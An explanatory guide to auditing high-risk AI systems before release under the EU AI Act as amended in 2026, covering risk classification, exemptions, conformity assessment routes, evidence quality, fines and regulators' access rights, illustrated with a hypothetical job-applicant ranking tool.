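# Auditing AI systems before deployment under the EU AI Act: the steps and the evidence

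## What does the AI Act require before release, and who does the checking?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and postponed its most demanding rules. Those rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before a company may sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must show that the system meets a list of legal requirements. A pre-deployment audit is a systematic check of whether the company can show this.

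### Product safety law for software

The Act borrows its procedures from EU product safety law, which also governs toys, lifts and medical devices. A toy maker makes the toy safe, gathers the proof, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the box, normally without applying to a ministry for a licence. Public authorities check toys already on sale and can have them withdrawn.

Under Article 16, the maker of a high-risk AI system must follow much the same sequence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the duties in full. The maker must meet the technical requirements, run a quality management system (written procedures and responsibilities for complying with the Act) and complete a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for demonstrating compliance. It must then sign an EU declaration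 of conformity, affix the CE marking and, for uses such as hiring, register the system in an EU database. Under Article 47, the company takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration, and must keep it and the technical file available to the authorities for ten years. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, no public official approves anything before the first sale, so compliance depends heavily on how well the company checks its own work.

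These duties fall on a minority of systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, the second level, may go on sale once they meet the requirements. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as a chatbot maker's duty to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which poses minimal or no risk and faces no comparable rules. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it belongs to a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, but the classification has exceptions that a company must work through case by case.

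The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The provider has nearly all the duties before release. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs.

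### An example: a tool that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical company with 400 employees and an annual turnover of €60 million has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and plans to start selling it to employers in early 2028. An employer enters a vacancy and uploads the CVs, the tool lists the applicants by score, and a recruiter decides whom to invite. The tool is built around a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. The company licenses this model from a larger firm and did not train a language model of its own.

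The company is the provider and the employers are the deployers. If the company also ranks applicants for its own vacancies, it is both. The model's supplier is not the provider of the ranking tool, but it has information the company needs, such as what the model does badly. Article 53 requires model suppliers to document capabilities and limitations for companies that build on their models. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between supplier and provider covering information, technical access and other help, and the European Union's amending regulation made breaches of that duty punishable by fines. It helps an auditor to read this contract early, because the company will be unable to get some of the evidence if it has no contractual right to test the model or to learn of changes to it.

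### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 hold the substance of what the provider must prove.

| Article | Subject | Requirement in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A documented process, running for the system's whole life, that finds and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 10 | Data | Training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, with an examination for bias |
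| 11 | Technical documentation | A file, ready before release and current afterwards, that demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logs of events, so that people can trace how the system worked |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly |
| 14 | Human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
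| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Appropriate levels of all three, with accuracy figures in the instructions |

None of these articles sets a pass mark. Accuracy must be "appropriate" and data "sufficiently representative", and the provider has to turn these words into numbers and defend them. Article 9 also requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. An auditor therefore has to judge both whether the ranking tool reached its threshold and whether that threshold was sensible for deciding who gets a job interview.

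### Audit, conformity assessment and the four kinds of checker

Article 3 defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The Act sets out how the assessment must run, and for a hiring tool the provider carries it out alone, under a procedure called internal control. The Act does not prescribe a pre-deployment audit under that name. The company decides the audit's scope and timing, and the audit produces a list of findings. Each finding is either that the system misses a requirement or that the evidence does not show that it meets one. A clean audit report does not entitle the company to use the CE marking, and a company that skips the audit breaks no rule as long as its conformity assessment is sound.

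Auditing is still worthwhile because internal control lets the people who built the system, or their colleagues, judge it. In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it before anyone signs the declaration. The work is rarely wasted, because the audit draws on the same material as the examination, testing and validation procedures that Article 17 already requires before, during and after development.

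Four kinds of checker may look at a system. They differ less in what they examine than in what they can decide.

| Checker | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor, on the provider's staff | What to report as a finding, and whether release must wait if company rules grant that power | Anything that binds an authority or a customer |
| Hired consultant | What to put in an independent opinion | Whether the system gets a certificate under the Act |
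| Notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated | Whether to issue, refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate | Whether an authority later takes action against the system |
| Market surveillance authority, a public body | Whether the provider must correct the system or take it off the market | Whether the provider may sign its declaration in the first place |

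A consultant's report does not shift the provider's legal responsibility, however well known the consultant is, though a buyer may mistake it for a certificate. A notified body's certificate has legal force and is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, according to the text in Osborne Clarke. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require a notified body, so the example company will never deal with one for its ranking tool.

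The company may well deal with the market surveillance authority. If the authority makes a reasoned request, the company must hand over the documentation that demonstrates conformity and any logs under its control. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the same documents through the authority, which matters for a hiring tool. If the firm that developed the model also sold the ranking tool, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would be the sole supervisor. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

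### Weak and strong evidence

One way to grade a piece of audit evidence is to ask how easily it could exist if the claim were false. Suppose the company claims that an applicant's name has no effect on the ranking. (The figures that follow are invented.)

A policy is the weakest evidence, because a company handbook that says engineers test every version for name effects doesn't show that they ran the tests. A dated record is better, such as a ticket showing that an engineer ran the test on version 2.1 on 3 March and a colleague reviewed it the next day. By interviewing the engineer or watching her run the test, the auditor can learn things the paperwork omits, such as that she uses the same forty names every time. The test results add numbers, for example that the system ranked 12 out of 1,000 pairs of CVs more than five places apart when only the name differed.

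The strongest evidence is a test that the auditor repeats on the version the company intends to release. The auditor also gets 12 with the original forty names, but gets 95 with forty new ones. The company's claim was therefore false, even though it reported its figure honestly.

This order holds for most questions about how a system behaves, but not for every question an auditor has. Article 9 requires the company to set its pass mark before it sees the test results. Only a dated record can show that it did, preferably one in a system where staff cannot change the date without being noticed. Rerunning the test cannot show when the mark was set. Article 17 requires written policies, so a missing policy is a finding even if the auditor has better evidence.

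### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which covers the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. Article 113 of the amended Act sets both dates, which were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The recitals, the explanatory preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, attribute the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. A Council of the EU document shows that the Commission first proposed to link the start of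 the rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, warns companies against treating the extension as a reason to wait, because the duties have not changed and take a long time to prepare for.

Dates are worth checking against the Regulation itself. The Parliament's briefing has the right application dates but gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Omnibus was adopted. The Regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and its footnotes record the Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. A more serious error for anyone planning an audit is the August 2026 start date for the high-risk rules, which pages from before July 2026 may still give.

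Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly from that date on. After such a change, the system must meet every requirement, including conformity assessment. According to Recital 39, the date that counts is when the first unit went on the market, so the provider may keep selling copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, and the bans on prohibited practices apply to both old and new systems.

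The example company cannot use the exemption because its first release is in early 2028. A launch in November 2027 could qualify, but for software the advantage may not last. If the company had launched then and later replaced its licensed model with a successor, it would struggle to argue that the design was the same. The effect of a routine patch is less clear, because the article refers to "significant changes", while the recital protects a system only as long as its design "remains unchanged", and a patch may change the design without changing it significantly.

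### Fines

The Act sets maximum fines, and member states write the detailed rules on penalties. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, including a provider's failure to meet its duties under Article 16. It is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises.

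The example company has 400 employees, too many for a small or medium-sized enterprise, which must have fewer than 250. Assuming it does not belong to a larger group, it is a "small mid-cap", a class the Omnibus added to the Act. The new Article 99(6a) gives small mid-caps the lower amount as well. The company's maximum fine is therefore 3% of €60 million, or €1.8 million, for most breaches, and €600,000 for misleading information. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide from before the change, limits the lower amount to small and medium-sized enterprises. Anyone relying on it would put the company's maximum for most breaches at €15 million, more than eight times the correct figure.

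The relief leaves out fines for prohibited practices, which Article 99(6a) does not mention. DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act* gives the maximum for these as €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. If the company added a feature that fell under the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, it could be fined up to €35 million, more than half its annual turnover.

A company can be fined for giving authorities misleading information, so it matters how the company keeps its audit records. A backdated test report is weak evidence inside the company, and sending it to an authority that has asked for proof can be a separate offence.

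### The order of the audit

An auditor who starts testing before the company has settled the tool's intended purpose does not know which use to test it for. The steps therefore run from the legal questions to the documents, and from the documents to the system:

1. Decide whether the system is high-risk, and write down the reasons.
2. Establish which conformity assessment procedure applies.
3. Check the quality management system, including whether staff follow it.
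4. Compare the technical file and the risk file with the system as it stands.
5. Examine the training and test data.
6. Test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
7. Check that the logs capture what they should.
8. Test whether the people overseeing the system can understand and override it.
9. Fix the findings, and repeat the tests that the fixes affect.
10. Complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking, register the system and release it.

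## Is the system high-risk, and how is that decision documented?

A provider must decide whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market, and no authority makes the decision for it. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk either through the product safety laws listed in Annex I or because its use is listed in Annex III. A system with an Annex III use can still be exempt under one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). Before applying Article 6, the company needs to know which systems it has, whether they legally count as AI, what its own role is under the Act, and whether Article 5 bans any of them.

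The fullest guide to these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The Act had set a deadline of 2 February, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so an auditor should check for a final version before relying on an example from the draft.

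Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. A company that departs from that approach should write down why.

Companies were unsure how to classify their systems before the Act became law. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, classified 106 company AI systems under the drafts then being negotiated. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. Legislators have since rewritten the classification rules, so these figures don't show how many systems are unclear today.

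### Inventory, definition and role

An inventory lists every system and feature that might count as AI, including any inside purchased software. The example company's product might contain one component that extracts text from CVs, another that scores applicants and a third that drafts interview invitations. The inventory should also show which component feeds which, because the company may have to classify connected components together. An auditor can check the list against records not written for the audit, such as the code repository, invoices from model suppliers and the public price list. If a feature is on the price list but not in the inventory, nobody has classified it.

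Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The ranking tool clearly meets this definition. A filter that applies a recruiter's rule to hide every application without a driving licence is not an AI system, because it infers nothing. The filter may exclude far more applicants than the ranking tool, but it is covered by other laws, such as those against discrimination, and not by the AI Act.

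The company must also settle its role for each system. It is the provider of the ranking tool, but it may not be the only one for long: under Article 25(1) a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party can become a provider in three ways:

- **Rebranding.** An employer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
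- **Modifying.** An employer makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. Retraining the ranking tool on the employer's own past hiring decisions could count, if the provider's assessment did not foresee it.
- **Repurposing.** An employer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An HR department that sets up a general office chatbot to score applicants could become a provider in this way.

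After such a change, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still help the new provider, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. It is uncertain how much configuration amounts to a new purpose, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Prohibited practices

Checking Article 5 before Article 6 saves time, because a conformity assessment cannot make a banned system lawful. A system that meets the description of both a prohibited practice and a high-risk use is prohibited, whatever safeguards the provider adds.

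The ban most relevant to hiring software is the one on using biometric data to infer emotions in the workplace. It would probably cover a video-interview feature that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. According to the European Commission, inferring emotions from the way someone types uses biometric data, but judging the tone of a typed cover letter does not.

The Digital Omnibus on AI added two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these rules without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of an image generator therefore needs test results showing that its safeguards work, while a sentence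 in the classification record is enough for a tool that only ranks CVs.

### The product route

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. Many AI features in regulated products don't meet both conditions.

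The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. Under the amended Article 3(14), however, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves solely non-safety aspects of, for example, user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control. This exclusion is limited by Article 6(1b), under which a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose.

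The European Commission uses household gas appliances to show when an AI system is a safety component. A system that optimises combustion to save energy is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function. A system that adjusts heating schedules to a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill. The Commission wrote these examples before the July amendment, but both conclusions hold under the new text.

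A provider therefore cannot settle the question by calling a function "optimisation". The provider's instructions and sales material show what the system is for, but only an analysis of the design shows what happens when it fails. An auditor would ask what the burner does if the AI sends an absurd value or stops responding, and would ideally watch an engineer trigger the fault.

A product does not meet the third-party condition if the outside assessment is required solely for risks that do not affect health or safety, such as some radio interference. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards, but in the Commission's view, using this option does not take the AI system out of the high-risk class.

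The draft's treatment of machinery is out of date. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This change does not affect the ranking tool, which is stand-alone software that no Annex I law covers.

### The use route

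Annex III lists specific uses under eight areas, including education, employment and migration. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if it serves one of the listed uses. For employment, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers uses that affect people already at work, such as decisions on promotion or dismissal.

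Tools with similar functions can be classified differently. A system that searches professional networks and gives a recruiter a shortlist is high-risk. A system that helps applicants tailor their CVs to a vacancy falls outside point 4(a), according to the European Commission, because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its recommendations. A program that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements also falls outside that point.

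Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions for use, sales material and other statements, as well as the technical documentation. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the technical documentation alone. If the provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies especially to general-purpose systems, for which high-risk uses are often feasible and foreseeable.

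A disclaimer does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider promotes the high-risk use elsewhere. Suppose a firm sells an office assistant and forbids its use for recruitment in the terms of service, but describes on its website how a retailer used it to shortlist 3,000 applicants. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is high-risk. An auditor should therefore read the website and sales presentations, watch a demonstration and ask the sales staff what customers buy the product for.

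The supplier's wording also affects its customers. If all of the supplier's materials clearly exclude recruitment, an employer that sets up the assistant to rank applicants may become the provider by repurposing it. Otherwise, the assistant was already high-risk when the supplier sold it.

Human involvement does not take a system out of Annex III. If a recruitment tool scores candidates, its purpose is still to evaluate them, even when a recruiter reviews every score. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so having it is not a reason to avoid the high-risk requirements. The European Commission accepts human involvement only as evidence for an exemption, for example to show that the AI only makes minor improvements to work a person has finished.

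A company also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. If several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats the combination as one system. This includes AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human direction. Suppose one agent collects applications, a second extracts skills and a third compares the skills with the vacancy. The company cannot exempt the second agent separately, even if its task looks clerical, because its output determines what the third one compares. A function can remain exempt if it is separable and its output does not materially influence the assessment.

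### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions, provided it does not profile people. The exemption does not apply to systems on the product route.

| Exemption | What the system must not do | Example that the Commission would exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Score, rank or label material as more or less useful | Checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register |
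| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Produce a materially different result | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment |
| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them | Replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review | Checking anonymised records of past hiring for bias |
| (d) Preparatory task | Evaluate the individual case or recommend an outcome | Sorting degrees into standard categories without weighing them |

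Exemption (c) allows the AI more influence than the other exemptions do. A system may compare a finished human decision with earlier ones, and a person may change the decision as a result. That person must re-examine the elements of the original assessment, so the system should explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

A provider whose system meets one condition does not have to prove separately that the system is harmless. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the general test in Article 6(3), which is whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision. A careful provider therefore shows both that its system fits the wording of a condition and that the system's output does not materially influence the outcome.

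A small change in function can remove an exemption. The European Commission would exempt a system that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it helps determine who can get the job. The two versions could share the same screen and underlying model, so the auditor needs to see what the user enters and what the system adds.

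### Why profiling rules out an exemption

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Article 3(52) uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The exemptions are for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision, but profiling produces a judgement about a person that a recruiter, for example, may adopt.

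Processing personal data is not always profiling. Grouping people by age or height, for example, is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to draw conclusions or make predictions. An auditor can test this by listing each output field and checking whether it contains a repeated fact or a judgement. "Worked at a bank from 2019 to 2023" is a fact from the CV, while "likely to stay for two years" is a prediction about the applicant.

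A hiring system that profiles either applicants or recruiters loses the exemption, so a company that checks only for profiling of applicants would miss cases where recruiters are profiled. The Commission gives the example of a system that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier patterns. The system could qualify for exemption (c), but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

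### The ranking tool and a CV reformatter

The ranking tool is high-risk because it filters applications and evaluates candidates, and point 4(a) lists both uses. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a list of the top five. In that example, recruiters can override the tool, but its scores remain a primary input to their decision.

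The tool does not qualify for any exemption from high-risk status. Ranking applicants is more than a narrow procedural task, and scoring each one is more than a preparatory task. The tool runs before anyone has assessed the applicants, so there is no human assessment for it to improve or compare with past decisions. It also profiles applicants by using their personal data to judge how well they suit a job, and that alone would rule out an exemption.

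Suppose the company also sells a version that only reformats CVs. It puts every applicant's education and employment history into the same template and lists the CVs in the order they arrived, without scores or summaries. A recruiter then reads all the CVs.

The reformatter is not high-risk, but the Commission's draft is inconsistent about why. In one passage, the Commission suggests that software displaying an unaltered employment history may fall outside point 4(a). In another, it treats a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database as within point 4(a) but exempt. It describes that tool's work as a narrow procedural task, which is exemption (a), but cites exemption (d).

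It is safer to assume that point 4(a) covers the reformatter and to claim exemption (a), with (d) as a second ground. The Commission accepts that both can apply to a procedural task that comes before the assessment. If point 4(a) turns out not to apply, the company will only have prepared a short document and a database entry unnecessarily. It would lack both if it wrongly assumed that the reformatter was outside Annex III.

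The reformatter would lose the exemption if it had a button that sorts CVs by fit, or if it added a line at the top of a CV calling the applicant a strong candidate. It would also lose the exemption if it became the first stage of the ranking tool, because the two would then form one system.

An auditor should test whether the tool only reformats CVs. In a hypothetical test, the auditor runs 500 CVs through it and compares the facts before and after. In 30 of them, the tool has removed a period of parental leave and made the jobs on either side look continuous. This error does not in itself change the tool's intended purpose, but it contradicts the company's claim that the tool alters only the layout. The company should fix the error and repeat the test before relying on the exemption.

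### What the classification record contains

A provider that uses an exemption must document its assessment before release and give it to the authorities on request. The European Commission expects the record to cover the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The Act does not require this record from a company that considers its system to be outside Annex III, but writing one is still sensible because an authority may later ask how the company reached that view.

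The following entries for the CV reformatter are invented.

| Question | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended purpose? | "HR productivity tool" | "Version 1.0 copies education and employment history into a fixed template. We checked the instructions, website and sales slides on 10 January 2028, and none mentions another use." |
| Why does Annex III apply? | "Used in HR" | "Employers use it on job applications, so we assume that point 4(a) applies." |
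| Why is the system exempt? | "A human makes the final decision" | "Exemption (a). The tool does not score, sort, hide or recommend. Test report 14 compares 500 CVs before and after processing." |
| Why is there no profiling? | "We comply with the GDPR" | "Each of the 22 output fields repeats a fact from the CV. The attached list shows the source of each field." |

The weak answer on the exemption, that a person makes the final decision, is often true, but it is also true of many high-risk systems and so doesn't show that the exemption applies. The strong answers cite a version, a date and a test, so that someone outside the company can check them.

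A good record also names the person who made the decision and lists the changes that would require a new review, such as a new output field, a new use in the sales material or a connection to another AI system. The auditor can compare this list with the release notes. If the company added a "best match" label in version 1.3 and the record still describes version 1.0, the company has no current evidence for its classification.

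### Registration, and what happens if an authority disagrees

The duties that Chapter III of the Act places on providers and deployers of high-risk systems do not apply to an exempt system. Its provider must still register it in the EU database, but with less information than a high-risk system requires. In 2026 the EU shortened the entry further by deleting from Annex VIII the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still describes the system's intended purpose and names the exemption. An employer can therefore check the database to confirm that the provider has claimed an exemption, but must ask the provider for its reasons.

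Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can evaluate a system if it suspects the provider has wrongly exempted it. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action. The provider would then have to produce the technical file, the risk management records and the rest of the evidence for a product that customers already use. Some of this evidence may be impossible to recover, such as proof that the provider set its accuracy threshold before it saw the results.

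The authority can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. A dated record with honest reasons is the provider's best evidence that it made a mistake in good faith. The record can count against the provider if it contradicts what the sales team was telling customers the week it was signed, for example that the system would give them a shortlist.

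## Which conformity assessment route applies, and what happens in it?

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out three routes for conformity assessment. The route depends on why the system is high-risk, so a provider that has documented its classification already has most of the information it needs to identify the route.

### The three routes

Internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system, applies to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, from critical infrastructure and education to the administration of justice. The ranking tool takes this route, and the company cannot get a notified body's certificate under the Act, even if a large customer asks for one. That could change, because Article 43(6) empowers the European Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to these uses.

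Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law, and common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. Providers can normally pick any notified body, but the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution.

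The third route is for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. For example, the maker of an AI-based scanner goes through one assessment that covers both the device and its AI. The provider follows the same procedure if the system also falls under Annex III.

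The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the rules for this route. Assessors must now also examine the quality management system that Article 17 requires, although the provider can include it in the quality management system it already runs under the product law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* prints the old and new wording of paragraph 3 together, so it is safer to read that paragraph in the EU's amending regulation.

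The new wording still leaves a problem for manufacturers that may assess their own products because they apply harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) allows self-assessment only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Yet under the same paragraph, the high-risk classification "does not affect the choice" of procedure. The paragraph does not explain how these two rules fit together while AI standards are missing. A cautious manufacturer would treat the standards condition as binding and plan for a notified body.

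### Internal control: the provider's own checks

Annex VI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces, sets out internal control in three checks. The provider must:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements;
3. verify that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after release, are consistent with that documentation.

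For the second check, the company would go through the requirements one at a time and ask whether the technical file proves that the tool meets each one. Article 14, for example, requires that a recruiter can override the ranking tool. A report of recruiters using the "override" button on realistic vacancies shows whether they can do this, while a screenshot shows only that the button exists.

The conformity assessment under Annex VI consists of examining information and comparing it with practice. It has no separate testing step, although other articles require the provider to test. A company could therefore complete the assessment by reading old test reports without running the tool, which is one more reason to audit the tool first.

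The third check finds files that describe a stricter process than the company follows. In an invented example, two engineers approve every change to the training data, according to the ranking tool's file, but the code repository shows that one engineer alone approved 14 of the last 40. The company must find out whether those 14 changes did any harm, and then correct the process or the file.

Before release there are no monitoring results, so the provider examines the monitoring plan. If the file includes a warning that the tool is less accurate on CVs translated from Polish, the provider cannot find out how often this matters with a plan that never records a CV's language. The Commission must publish guidance on such plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to the ranking tool.

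Annex VI does not require an assessment report, but the company should write one because the declaration of conformity is based on the assessment. A useful report lists, for each requirement, the evidence, the system version, and the reviewer's name and conclusion. A report that only says "complies" for all seven articles and was signed on the day of release would be weak evidence that anyone did the checks.

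### An Annex VII application, from filing to surveillance

Suppose another company sells shops a system that infers customers' moods from camera images. This is emotion recognition, which the Act bans in workplaces but treats as high-risk in most other settings. Without standards to follow, the company must use the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which requires a notified body. It submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the product's technical file.

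The first application contains the documents describing the quality management system, the company's procedures for keeping it effective, and a list of the AI systems it covers, with a technical file for each. The company also declares that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the company later wants to change the quality management system or add an AI system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether to reassess.

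In the second part, the notified body examines the technical file. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if the company measured accuracy on 2,000 studio photographs, the notified body could ask for the same measurement on footage from ceiling cameras in shops, where faces are smaller and often turned away.

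If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which identifies the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on its validity. A buyer should read those details, because a certificate for version 3 used with fixed cameras may not cover version 4 on a mobile phone. If the notified body refuses because of the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

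Annex VII sets no deadline for the notified body's decision. A company with a fixed launch date therefore needs to agree on a timetable with the body and allow time for extra tests.

The notified body continues to supervise the company after issuing the certificate. It carries out periodic audits of the quality management system, reports on them and may retest certified systems. The company must let it into the premises where staff design, develop and test the systems. The company must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate is enough.

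### What assessors may demand to see

Notified bodies get their access rights from Annex VII, and market surveillance authorities get theirs mainly from Article 74. Their rights to access documents and data are similar, but their rights to access the system's internals differ.

| Material | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Receives it with the application | Full access where necessary for its task |
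| Training, validation and test data | Full access where necessary for its task, including remotely | Full access where necessary for its task, including remotely |
| Further tests | Can require them from the provider or run its own | Relies on its general powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 |
| Trained model and its parameters | Access as a last resort | No express right in Article 74 |
| Source code | No express right in Annex VII | Access as a last resort |

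The trained model consists largely of parameters, the numbers learned from data. An assessor who has the model can run thousands of inputs through it and study how the output changes. The source code is the program that engineers wrote around the model. The ranking tool's code might contain a rule that deducts points for a gap in employment, which the assessor would not find by examining the model alone.

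To get access to the trained model, a notified body must make a reasoned request and must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. Its access remains subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. An authority that wants source code must also give reasons. It must need the code to assess conformity, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A provider with poor documentation is therefore more likely to have to disclose its source code.

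The AI Office can use the Article 74 powers on the systems it supervises, by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any information it gives must be correct. The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it.

The ranking tool's provider should prepare for a request from an authority. The provider can hand over the CVs it used for its own training and tests, but it can supply the licensed model's data or parameters only if its contract with the supplier allows this.

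An auditor can rehearse such a request by asking for the exact data used to test version 2.1. If the engineers find five folders with similar names and cannot tell which one they used, the auditor records a finding, even if all five contain good data.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard turns the Act's broad requirements into more specific ones. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards for high-risk AI in a joint committee. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they show that it doesn't. A provider that doesn't follow one has to justify its own method.

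The presumption starts only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first checks whether each published standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission also notes that a presumption can rest on part of a standard, but only for the requirements that part covers.

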